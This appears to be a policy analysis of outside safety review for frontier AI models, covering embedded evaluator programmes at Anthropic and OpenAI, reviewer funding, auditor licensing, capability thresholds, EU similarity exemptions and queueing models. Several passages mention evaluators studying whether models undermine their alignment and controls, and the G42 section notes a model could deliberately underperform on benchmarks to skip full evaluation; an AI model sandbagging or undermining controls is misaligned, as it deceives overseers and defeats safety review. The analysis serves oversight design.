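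According to Reuters, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. METR may question the redactions publicly as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

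Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can dispute this publicly |
| 3 | Employee-like | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face. How much scrutiny the programme adds depends on the partners' tiers as well as their number, since a first-tier evaluator cannot publish a critical report without Anthropic's consent.

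METR's terms came after a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His argument is convincing for a complete audit. Once access is this broad, reviewers are limited by reading time, and more documents would not help. But six people could examine a few important claims thoroughly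 if they chose them in advance and said what they had left out.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies the behaviour of AI models. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

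| Assessor | People and time | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | OpenAI can withhold material and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later a test of its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
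| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Can publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Not stated | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

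Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the pilot. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

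Critics objected mainly that these arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI has set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. (The magazine's parent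 organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics but still welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up. The assessors will see training checkpoints, internal test results and records of how models behaved during training, which outside reviewers working in a short window before release have rarely seen.

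Goodfire's role is the hardest to count as outside review. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its work adds more to OpenAI's own capacity than to independent scrutiny.

The reported terms at both companies give evaluators no power to delay a release. The OpenAI assessments concentrate on training and internal use, and Transluce's six weeks will run into January. Neither company should count a model as fully reviewed before release merely because outside evaluators were on site. The evaluators would need to report which version they tested and when they finished.

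### Who could pay

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which covers the computing costs. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the developer, but it leaves reviewers dependent on donors and on how much computing power the developer chooses to provide. This arrangement would be hard to expand to every major release.

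Tax funding avoids that dependence, but CAISI's has stayed at $10 million for three years while models have become more numerous and more capable.

Developers could instead pay fees to a public reviewer. Raising CAISI's annual funding from about $15 million to Obernolte's $100 million would take about $85 million more a year. Split equally, that would cost each of the six companies that signed the White House accord about $14 million. If the fee were charged per model instead, it would be about $2.6 million, assuming 33 models a year.

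Whether developers pay per model or per year matters because American reviews are voluntary. A developer could avoid a fee per model by submitting fewer models, so the fee would discourage the reviews it was meant to fund. A yearly fee that didn't depend on the number of models submitted would not have this effect, but it would probably have to be compulsory to provide reliable funding.

Drug reviews are the best-known test of such fees. The FDA used the fees it collected under the 1992 law to hire several hundred more reviewers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The deadlines that came with the fees also allowed for new staff working slowly at first. The FDA had to decide only 55% of applications on time in 1994, and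 the required share rose in steps to 90% in 1997.

A 2003 study by Daniel Carpenter, who also studied the FDA's deadlines, and three co-authors found that the agency's approval times depended on the number of reviewers, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for them. If that also holds for AI, Congress could speed up evaluations as much by giving CAISI more tax money as by charging fees. Fees would mainly help if Congress refused to provide that money.

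Fees gave the drug industry some influence over the FDA's priorities. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates new targets with the companies before Congress renews it. Until 2002 the agency could not use fee money to monitor drugs already on sale. The Government Accountability Office found that companies had withdrawn a somewhat higher share of drugs for safety reasons since the fees began. Withdrawals are so rare that a few could change this comparison, and it does not show that the fees caused harm.

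Two features of the drug law would be useful for AI. Congress required tax funding to stay above a minimum, so that fees would add to it instead of replacing it. Companies also owe the fee whatever the FDA decides, so a reviewer does not earn more by approving a drug. The incentive to pay would be harder to copy, because drug companies pay in order to get the approval they need to sell a new drug, whereas an AI developer can usually release its model without approval.

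### Who could certify private reviewers

Governments could also license private organisations to do the reviews and let each developer choose and pay one. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license and oversee such auditors. Transformer reports that the draft would require the biggest developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow its recommendations. The draft would therefore create work for auditors without giving them the power to block a release.

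As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This would give them a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. The register would show how many people and firms offer AI audits, but many of them might be unable to test the most advanced models.

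Probably few organisations can do a full review. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have named only six organisations as evaluators in their new programmes, and METR works with both. The other four signatories of the White House accord also have to hire an external auditor by the end of December. Auditing takes different skills from testing a model for dangerous abilities, so accounting and consulting firms may be able to meet much of this demand. But if a government set the standard low enough to license dozens of firms quickly, the queue would appear to shrink even though there would be no more people able to do a full review than before.

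Aircraft certification shows what can go wrong when a regulator delegates checks it has too few people to supervise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its work. At the time of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees in this role, or roughly 33 each.

The 737 MAX had a new flight-control function, MCAS, that could repeatedly push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. It contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough, partly because the agency received incomplete, fragmented information. A House committee later published a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who did this delegated work reported feeling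 undue pressure.

The crashes do not prove that delegation is always unsafe. Regulators had used it for decades while flying became much safer. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary recommended that the FAA keep the system and improve it. The FAA's own engineers might also have missed the danger if Boeing had given them the same incomplete information.

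At the end of 2020, Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, made it an offence for a company to interfere with them, and limited delegation for new safety-critical features until the FAA had examined those features. OpenAI, by contrast, approves the individual Transluce assessors who review it. Checking assessors for security risks is reasonable, but under a licensing scheme the public body should decide who is qualified.

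A reviewer of AI models could divide its work similarly. Licensed firms could rerun established tests, where another reviewer can easily check the results, while public specialists assess new or unexplained abilities. CAISI would still need enough skilled staff to recognise which abilities are new and to repeat some of the private firms' tests. A licensing scheme's budget therefore has to cover those staff, or CAISI could end up supervising reviews it does not understand.

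## Sending fewer models to full review

A reviewer can also shorten its queue by giving some models a lighter review, or none. For the invented team, 10% fewer submissions cut the average time in the system from 100 days to 53. That is a good result only if nearly all the models left out of full review are harmless.

### Capability thresholds

With a threshold, a model goes to full review only if it exceeds a set level of ability or size. The US scheme uses a classified test of cyber skill. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise developers to assess their own models' cyber skills in advance and to get security clearances for staff who will handle the government's tests.

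It is unclear how many models this threshold keeps out of the queue. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that people familiar with the plan told Politico the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt cheaper software. But later that month a senior National Security Agency official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the official meant every new model, the threshold would remove very few from the queue. An exemption based on price would also be a poor screen, because a cheap model can still be good at hacking.

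Keeping the threshold secret also creates extra work. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that smaller AI companies have no way to know what it is. They must either guess or ask, and each question adds a case for the government to screen.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, suggests adding a public screen to the secret tests. US export rules have worked this way for decades. The government kept its assessment methods classified but published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations. A public limit on computing power or ability would let most AI developers see for themselves that their models don't need full review. Some would probably keep their models just below the limit, so officials would have to keep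 revising it.

The EU's AI Act sets a public threshold. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A developer can calculate this before training ends, without a reviewer running any tests. But a fixed threshold catches more models each year as computing power gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that its rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They want the European Commission to update the threshold, consider thresholds based on models' abilities, and give developers a quick way to argue that a model is not among the most advanced.

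A review threshold based on training compute can also miss a dangerous model. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, that model could fall below the threshold and skip full review.

### Developers' own screens

Developers use thresholds to decide which models their own staff should evaluate fully. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the rules, but companies have since changed some of them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version shown here.

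| Developer | What leads to a fuller evaluation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A fourfold rise in effective compute since the last fully assessed model, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| Google DeepMind | The first outside release of a new model, or a later version with meaningful new abilities or a material rise in performance |
| Microsoft | Signs of frontier-level ability in a screening test, repeated at least every six months |
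| Naver | Three months since the last evaluation, or a sixfold rise in performance |
| G42 | Preliminary tests that cannot rule out a hazardous ability |

(Effective compute is a measure of training that also counts gains from more efficient methods.)

The old Anthropic rule was useful in two ways. It compared each model with the last one that had been fully assessed, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger another full assessment. Its six-month limit covered improvements that nobody had a good way to measure.

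G42, an Emirati company, presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have already found to be clearly below it. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on that evaluation being right. Benchmark scores can also mislead. A model that saw the questions during training will score too high, and reviewers will waste some time evaluating it in full. A model that scores too low, because of poor prompting or because it underperformed on purpose, could be dangerous and still skip the full evaluation.

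### Lighter review for similar models

The EU's Code lets developers reduce their work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The earlier model must have passed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the earlier model in detail and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

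The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from a negligible margin. The developer may disregard small gains that add no material risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

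Developers apply this test to each risk separately, and a model that qualifies for one risk does not need an independent outside evaluation for that risk. For example, an update that improves a model's hacking skills but not its biology skills could skip outside evaluation for biology and still need it for cyber. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also does not require the developer to publish a summary of its report on such a model. The public may never learn why a model skipped outside review.

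If a developer compares each new version only with the one before, small increases in capability can add up without triggering a full review. Suppose each version scores 2 points higher than the last on a 100-point hacking test, and the developer treats a 3-point increase as negligible. Ten versions could pass, and the tenth would score 20 points above the model that had the full review. If the developer compared every version with that model instead, the second would fail because it scored 4 points higher. The Code seems to require a fixed reference like this, because a version that skipped parts of the assessment cannot serve as a reference for later ones. The exception for models already on the market in July 2025 gives less assurance, since some of them may never have had a comparable review.

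A second weakness is that the developer makes the comparison itself, with light benchmarks that can miss a new skill. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped, and users could have access to the new model throughout that time.

### When no outside evaluator is available

The Code requires independent outside evaluators for a model that is not similarly safe. A developer may go ahead without them if it searched early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days), promptly notified any evaluators it identified, and still could not appoint a qualified one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

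This exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also hides the shortage. If every qualified evaluator is busy, the developer's own assessment becomes the only one and nobody has to wait. In the terms used earlier, outside review changes from "gate" to "release regardless."

A developer could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered too little access or put too many restrictions on what evaluators may publish. The Code requires the developer to provide adequate access, information and time, but the developer's account lists an evaluator that turned down a bad offer only as unavailable. If evaluators published their refusals and the reasons for them, the EU's AI Office could tell whether evaluators were scarce or the developer had offered poor terms.

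### One review for a family of models

Developers often release several versions of a model, such as a smaller one, one trained for programming and one with extra tools. In the Code's glossary, "model" generally means all the versions that together create a risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. One assessment can therefore cover a whole family of versions. But in similarity comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a developer cannot exempt a whole family because one version is safe.

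Testing the strongest version in a model family with its safeguards removed gives a rough upper limit on what the weaker versions can do, but their safeguards still need separate checks. Suppose a family has six versions, a full review takes 10 days and a check of one version's safeguards takes 1 day. One full review and five checks take 15 days, compared with 60 for six full reviews. This approach can miss a dangerous ability in a version that isn't weaker in every respect. For example, extra training on biology could give a small model a skill that a larger one lacks. OpenAI's policy therefore covers updates and smaller derived models that show an unexpectedly large rise in ability.

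China applies a similar idea to products. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) explains that China's 2023 interim rules require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The rules therefore select services by their possible influence on the public, and the system is closely tied to censorship. A service that passes may not have been tested for dangerous hacking or biological skills.

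A product that only calls a model already on file can use a lighter registration with a local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced that 238 services completed the full filing in 2024, bringing the total to 302, and that 105 products completed the lighter registration that year. The lighter route handled about three in ten of the year's completed cases. Because these figures leave out how many companies applied, gave up or were still waiting, they cannot show whether the lighter route shortened the queue.

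### How accurate a screen must be

Every method so far depends on a quick test or rule to pick out the models that need a full review. How many dangerous models can such a screen miss before it does more harm than good?

Suppose a reviewer has 900 days of work to spend on 200 models. One option is a rushed review of 4.5 days each, which finds 60% of the dangerous ones. The other is to screen every model in half a day, then give a full ten-day review to those the screen passes on. A full review finds 90% of the dangerous models it sees. If the screen passes on a share s of all the dangerous models, the second option finds 0.9 × s of them. It beats the rushed reviews only if:

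0.9 × s > 0.6, or s > 0.67

If the screen sends 80% of the dangerous models to full review, the reviewer finds 72% of all the dangerous models, compared with 60% when rushing every review. If it sends only 60% of them, the reviewer finds 54%, which is worse than rushing. The screen must also be selective, because screening takes 100 of the 900 days and leaves time for 80 full reviews. If it sends 120 models to full review, the reviewer has a backlog again.

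The reviewer can estimate s with the random checks suggested earlier for quick tests, by fully reviewing some of the models that the screen rejects. Suppose the screen sends 40 of 200 models to full review, and 18 are found dangerous. The reviewer then fully reviews 40 of the other 160, chosen at random, and finds one dangerous model. Since the reviewer checked a quarter of the rejected models, the best estimate is that full reviews of all 160 would have found four. The estimate of s is then 18 ÷ (18 + 4), or 82%. Dangerous models that full reviews miss do not affect this figure if the reviews miss the same share in both groups.

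With only one discovery, however, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from 50% to 95%, so the screen could still be worse than rushing every review. Even if the 40 checks had found nothing, up to ten detectable dangerous models could remain among the 160, and s could be as low as 64%. The reviewer would need 45 checks with no discoveries to be 95% confident that s was above 67%.

The 40 checks take 400 days, as long as the 40 reviews of models that the screen flagged. At 33 models a year, the team would need six years to screen 200 models, and the screen would be long out of date by then. Several reviewers could pool their results to get an answer sooner. They could also run the screen on older models that full reviews have already found dangerous. That would quickly show whether the screen detects known dangers, but not whether it would catch a new one.

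Random checks also make a screen harder to cheat. A developer that tunes a model to score just below the cutoff might still get a full review, as long as it can't predict which models the reviewer will pick.

### Completeness checks and deposits

Reviewers can also refuse to start until a submission is ready. A check beforehand could confirm that the reviewers' access works, that the version is the one the developer plans to release, that the safeguards have the right settings, and that the developer has answered the reviewers' questions. It would probably have caught the faulty set-up that stopped UK AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's safeguards, although only OpenAI could have fixed it.

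Suppose one in five submissions has a fault that wastes three days of the hypothetical team's time. Faults then take up 0.6 of the 10 days that an average review takes. If a check lasting a tenth of a day caught all of them, the average would fall to 9.5 days, including the check, and the time in the system would fall from 100 days to about 66.

Part of that gain might not be real, because a returned submission leaves the reviewer's queue while the developer is still waiting. A reviewer could make its figures look excellent by returning every submission over a trivial fault. Reviewers should therefore measure the wait from the first submission, and publish how many submissions they return and why.

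A deposit instead targets developers that book a review before they know whether they will need it. The reviewer could return the money if the developer delivers a working model on the agreed date and keep it otherwise. Unlike a fee, this would cost a well-prepared developer almost nothing. But it would do little to deter the largest companies unless it were huge, and a huge deposit could shut out small ones.

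Charges can also change what people submit. According to Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), when the European Patent Office raised the price of long lists of claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. AI developers charged per model might likewise submit several versions as one, leaving the reviewer with as much to test as before.

### A cap on accepted work

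Naito's paper proposes a general design for institutions whose experts have to check AI-assisted work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. It starts from a simple limit:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of submissions in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L exceeds C, some submissions get no real review or all of them get a shallower one. None of the design's three parts requires anyone to judge the content of a submission.

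The first is a score that estimates the load from things a program can count:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a feature of the submission, such as its length, divided by the median for past submissions, and each w is a weight. If all the weights are 1, a patent application with twice the usual number of claims and three times the usual length scores 6. A low value for one feature cannot cancel out a high value for another. For AI models, a reviewer might count the risk areas to test, the model's versions and the tools it can use.

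The second part caps reviewers' time, for example at 100 hours a week for the whole office. Reviewers take submissions in the order they joined the queue and carry unfinished work over to the next week. The third part controls entry to the queue. Submissions with a high score, or from someone who has used up their allowance, join only after a person with verified identity has waited at an office, for instance for two hours multiplied by how far the score exceeds the threshold. Naito uses waiting time instead of a fee because a fee large enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many others. He does not recommend this scheme as it stands, and offers it only as proof that such an entrance is possible.

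The wait would not stop an AI company. In Naito's example, a submission has twice the threshold score and is worth 10,000 to its owner, and the person waiting earns 30 an hour. The base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the owner. Releasing a major AI model is worth far more than 10,000, and its developer could easily pay someone to wait.

The most useful part of the paper for AI reviewers is its warning about the cap. The backlog, measured in days of work, changes from one period to the next as follows:

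new backlog = max(0, old backlog + A − K)

A is the work that arrives in the period and K is the cap. Suppose the invented team received 0.105 models a day at 10 days each. In 100 days, 105 days of work would arrive and the team would do 100, so the backlog would grow by 5 days of work. The cap would protect the reviewers from overwork and keep each review thorough, but the queue would grow by nearly two models a year. To stop that growth, the institution has to limit what it lets in, for example through quotas or lotteries. Naito argues that a cap at least turns a hidden decline in quality into an open choice about who gets reviewed.

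Naito also compares limits on submissions with hiring. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. In his simulation, a limit on submissions combined with the score delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and better tools alone. That advantage disappeared in most runs if people learned to game the score within about six years. These results depend on growth rates that Naito assumed rather than measured, and no institution has tried the design.

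The paper also assumes that anyone can submit. Only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, so a reviewer could probably agree with each of them on a yearly number of submissions and do without most of the paper's design. The design would suit AI review better if many more developers built such models.

### PJM's pause on new requests

PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., tried a much stricter cap. PJM must study how a new power plant would affect the grid before the plant can connect. By 2022, about 2,500 projects were waiting for these studies. Many were speculative, because a place in the queue cost little.

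In November 2022 federal regulators approved a plan to put new requests on hold while PJM worked through the old ones. PJM also stopped taking projects strictly in order of arrival. Developers had to show that they controlled the land and pay increasing deposits, and projects that needed few grid upgrades could get a faster review.

The old queue shrank a great deal over the next three years, partly because PJM finished studies and partly because developers withdrew. But companies with new projects had to wait until 2026 for a new round of studies to begin. Electricity demand was rising fast, and in 2025 PJM made a one-time exception that let 51 projects, totaling about 12 gigawatts, join the studies ahead of other newcomers. PJM also reported that plants with roughly 46 gigawatts of capacity had cleared its process but were not yet built, and blamed problems with finance, permits and equipment.

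The pause cleared old cases, but the deposits and land rules came in at the same time, so nobody can say how much the pause achieved by itself. It also moved part of the waiting to companies that could not yet enter the queue. A reviewer of AI models that stopped accepting new ones for a year would also see its backlog fall. But an AI model, unlike a power plant, can usually go into use without the reviewer's approval, so most of the models turned away would be released unreviewed.

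### Fewer and larger releases

Developers can submit fewer models for review by combining small updates into one release. Suppose developers paired up all their submissions to the invented team, and reviewing two updates together took 15 days instead of the 20 needed to review them separately. The team would receive 0.045 submissions a day, and its utilisation would fall from 0.9 to about 0.68. The time in the system would fall from 100 days to about 46, or slightly less because pairing also makes submissions more regular. The first update in each pair would wait an average of 11 days for the second.

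Larger releases are also harder to review. After a big jump in ability, the model is less likely to qualify as similar to an earlier one, and reviewers have more trouble tracing a new problem to a particular change. If a combined review took the full 20 days, the team's workload would not change. Developers may use an unreleased model inside the company for months, so postponing its release does not postpone the risks of internal use.

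### Which model to review first

When several models are waiting, first come, first served is not always the best order. To minimise the total cost of delay, a reviewer should start with the model that has the highest cost of delay per day of review. Suppose one team has three models waiting:

| Model | Cost of each day's delay | Review time | Cost of delay per day of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | 20 days | $50,000 |
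| B | $600,000 | 5 days | $120,000 |
| C | $300,000 | 10 days | $30,000 |

Model B should go first, even though A is the most expensive to delay. Putting B ahead of A delays A by 5 days, which costs $5 million, and finishes B 20 days sooner, which saves $12 million. The order B, A, C costs $38.5 million in total, compared with $45.5 million for A, B, C.

The order of review depends on whose losses from delay the reviewer counts. If it counts developers' lost sales, the richest companies will usually go first, and every company will have a reason to exaggerate its losses. A public reviewer should count harm to the public, which depends on whether release must wait for review. If it must, the public goes without a useful model's benefits during the delay, such as help in finding security flaws. If developers release models without waiting, people use unchecked models until the review is done,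 so the most dangerous and widely used models should go first.

The rule also favours short reviews. A model with strange new abilities may need a long review, which moves it down the list even though it may be the most important to examine. A reviewer that bases the urgency of each review on the model's possible harm can correct for this, but only if it accounts for the strange abilities before anyone has tested them.

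Giving some models priority makes others wait longer. If half of the submissions to the invented team had priority, they would wait about 16 days for a review to begin and the other half about 164, while the average would still be 90. If submissions rose to 0.105 a day, of which 0.06 had priority, the priority models would wait only about 25 days, so their developers would see little wrong. But the team would have time for just 0.04 of the remaining 0.045 models a day, and the wait for those would keep growing. If the team also ranked the ordinary models by cost, the one at the bottom might never get a review, because new arrivals could keep overtaking it.

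A reviewer can prevent this by raising a model's priority the longer it waits, or by reserving every fifth review for the oldest case. Naito suggests basing priority lanes on the formal type of a case, which is easier to check than a claim of urgency. For AI models, one such type could be an urgent fix to a model already in use. These rules only redistribute the waiting. A team that receives more work than it can do will have to turn some models away, and it is better to tell their developers at the start than to leave the models at the bottom of the list.

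## When limiting submissions is legitimate, and when it avoids scrutiny

Developers can shorten the review queue by releasing fewer models, or by releasing as many as before and sending fewer of them to reviewers. Reviewers cannot tell from their own records which happened.

### Fewer releases or fewer reviews

If the hypothetical team's submissions fall from 33 models a year to 30, the average time a model spends in the system drops from 100 days to a little over 50, regardless of what the developers do with the other three models.

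| What developers do with the other three models | Models put into use | Full reviews before use | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Release them without review | 33 | 30 | 91% |
| Use them only inside the company | 33 | 30 | 91% |

Coverage shows whether a shorter queue came from fewer models or from less reviewing, but only if it includes internal use. A developer that counted only public releases would report 100% in the last row too.

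A coverage figure of 91% also doesn't show which models went unreviewed. The public may have lost very little if they were small updates to models that had passed a review, but if they were the three most capable models of the year, the reviewers spent their time on the wrong ones.

Postponed models can look like dropped ones for a while. If several developers hold models back in autumn and submit them all in January, the queue will be short in December and then grow quickly. A fall in submissions is convincing only after enough time has passed for postponed models to be submitted.

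### Why a toll or a cap can help

The best-known argument for limiting entry to a queue comes from *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (1969), in which the operations researcher Pinhas Naor showed that people who join a queue for their own benefit make it longer than is best for them as a group.

In Naor's model, a newcomer sees how long the queue is and joins if:

n ≤ Rμ/C

Here n is the newcomer's place in line, counting the model under review. R is what a reviewed release is worth to the developer, μ is the number of reviews the team can finish per day, and C is the cost of each day's delay. Suppose a release is worth $10 million, a day's delay costs $100,000, and the team finishes 0.1 reviews a day. Developers will join the line until 10 models are waiting or under review.

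The fifth developer in line expects to spend 50 days there, at a cost of $5 million, so it still gains $5 million by joining. But its model will also delay later arrivals, and it pays nothing for that delay. The next table compares three caps, assuming developers still try to submit 0.09 models a day.

| Most models allowed in the system | Who would choose this cap | Share turned away | Average time in the system | Total gain per day |
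|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each developer deciding for itself | 5% | 46 days | $457,000 |
| 4 | Developers as a group | 16% | 24 days | $577,000 |
| 2 | A reviewer that wants the most income from tolls | 30% | 15 days | $538,000 |

(The total gain is the value of the reviewed releases minus the cost of delay. It ignores tolls, which only move money from developers to the reviewer.)

A cap of four models raises the total gain by about a quarter. A toll of $5.5 million would have the same effect, because the fourth developer in line would still gain by joining but the fifth would not. The last row shows why it matters who sets the toll. A reviewer that kept the money and maximized its revenue would charge $8 million and turn away nearly twice as many models as developers would want.

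Naor's queueing model assumes that a customer who stays away goes home and affects nobody else. That is roughly right where AI models must be reviewed before release, because a model that misses its review stays unused, although the public also goes without its benefits. Where review is voluntary, the developer can release the model without it, which could harm outsiders.

Adding to R the expected damage that a review would have prevented accounts for that harm. If that damage is $10 million per model, the best cap rises from four to six. At $32 million it rises to 10, which is where developers would have stopped by themselves, so any toll that turned models away would do more harm than good. Above $32 million, a government might do better to pay developers to submit. Naor's argument therefore supports a toll or a cap under a gate, but gives little support for one where developers release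 the rejected models unreviewed.

### Should development wait for reviewers?

A broader reason for limits is that companies should not build powerful models faster than anyone can check them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. He was writing about safety work in general, but the argument also applies to review. New reviewers take months to become useful, and a review can only help prevent a disaster if it happens beforehand. If reviews cannot go faster without getting worse, releases have to slow down.

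Pressure on reviewers may be growing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that METR found ability on well-specified tasks at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Faster progress does not have to mean more models, but if it doubled submissions to a team at 45% utilisation, the average time a submission spends waiting and under review would rise from about 18 days to 100.

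The argument depends on reviews finding the dangers. If reviews often end without an answer, as Apollo Research's review of Claude Opus 4.6 did, then waiting for them delays release and adds little safety. The argument also depends on competitors, because one company's delay gives reviewers little relief if its rivals' models fill the time it frees. While Anthropic was holding models back in the autumn, Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

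Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He also thinks American companies have some time to spare, since they usually lead Chinese ones, though rarely by more than 6 to 12 months.

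Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). For them, faster review would not solve the problem, because no review could make such a system acceptable.

Amodei considers two ways a law could slow AI development. It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block models that pass an ability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* notes that Amodei's essay suggests an agency such as CAISSI could set the thresholds but doesn't propose values for them.

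A limit on computing power would slow the arrival of new models without requiring more tests, while ability thresholds would require someone to measure each model and its safeguards. Amodei's proposed law would also make outside testing mandatory and require companies to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. A law meant to slow development could therefore lengthen the review backlog unless Congress paid for many more testers.

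### How developers could get round a limit

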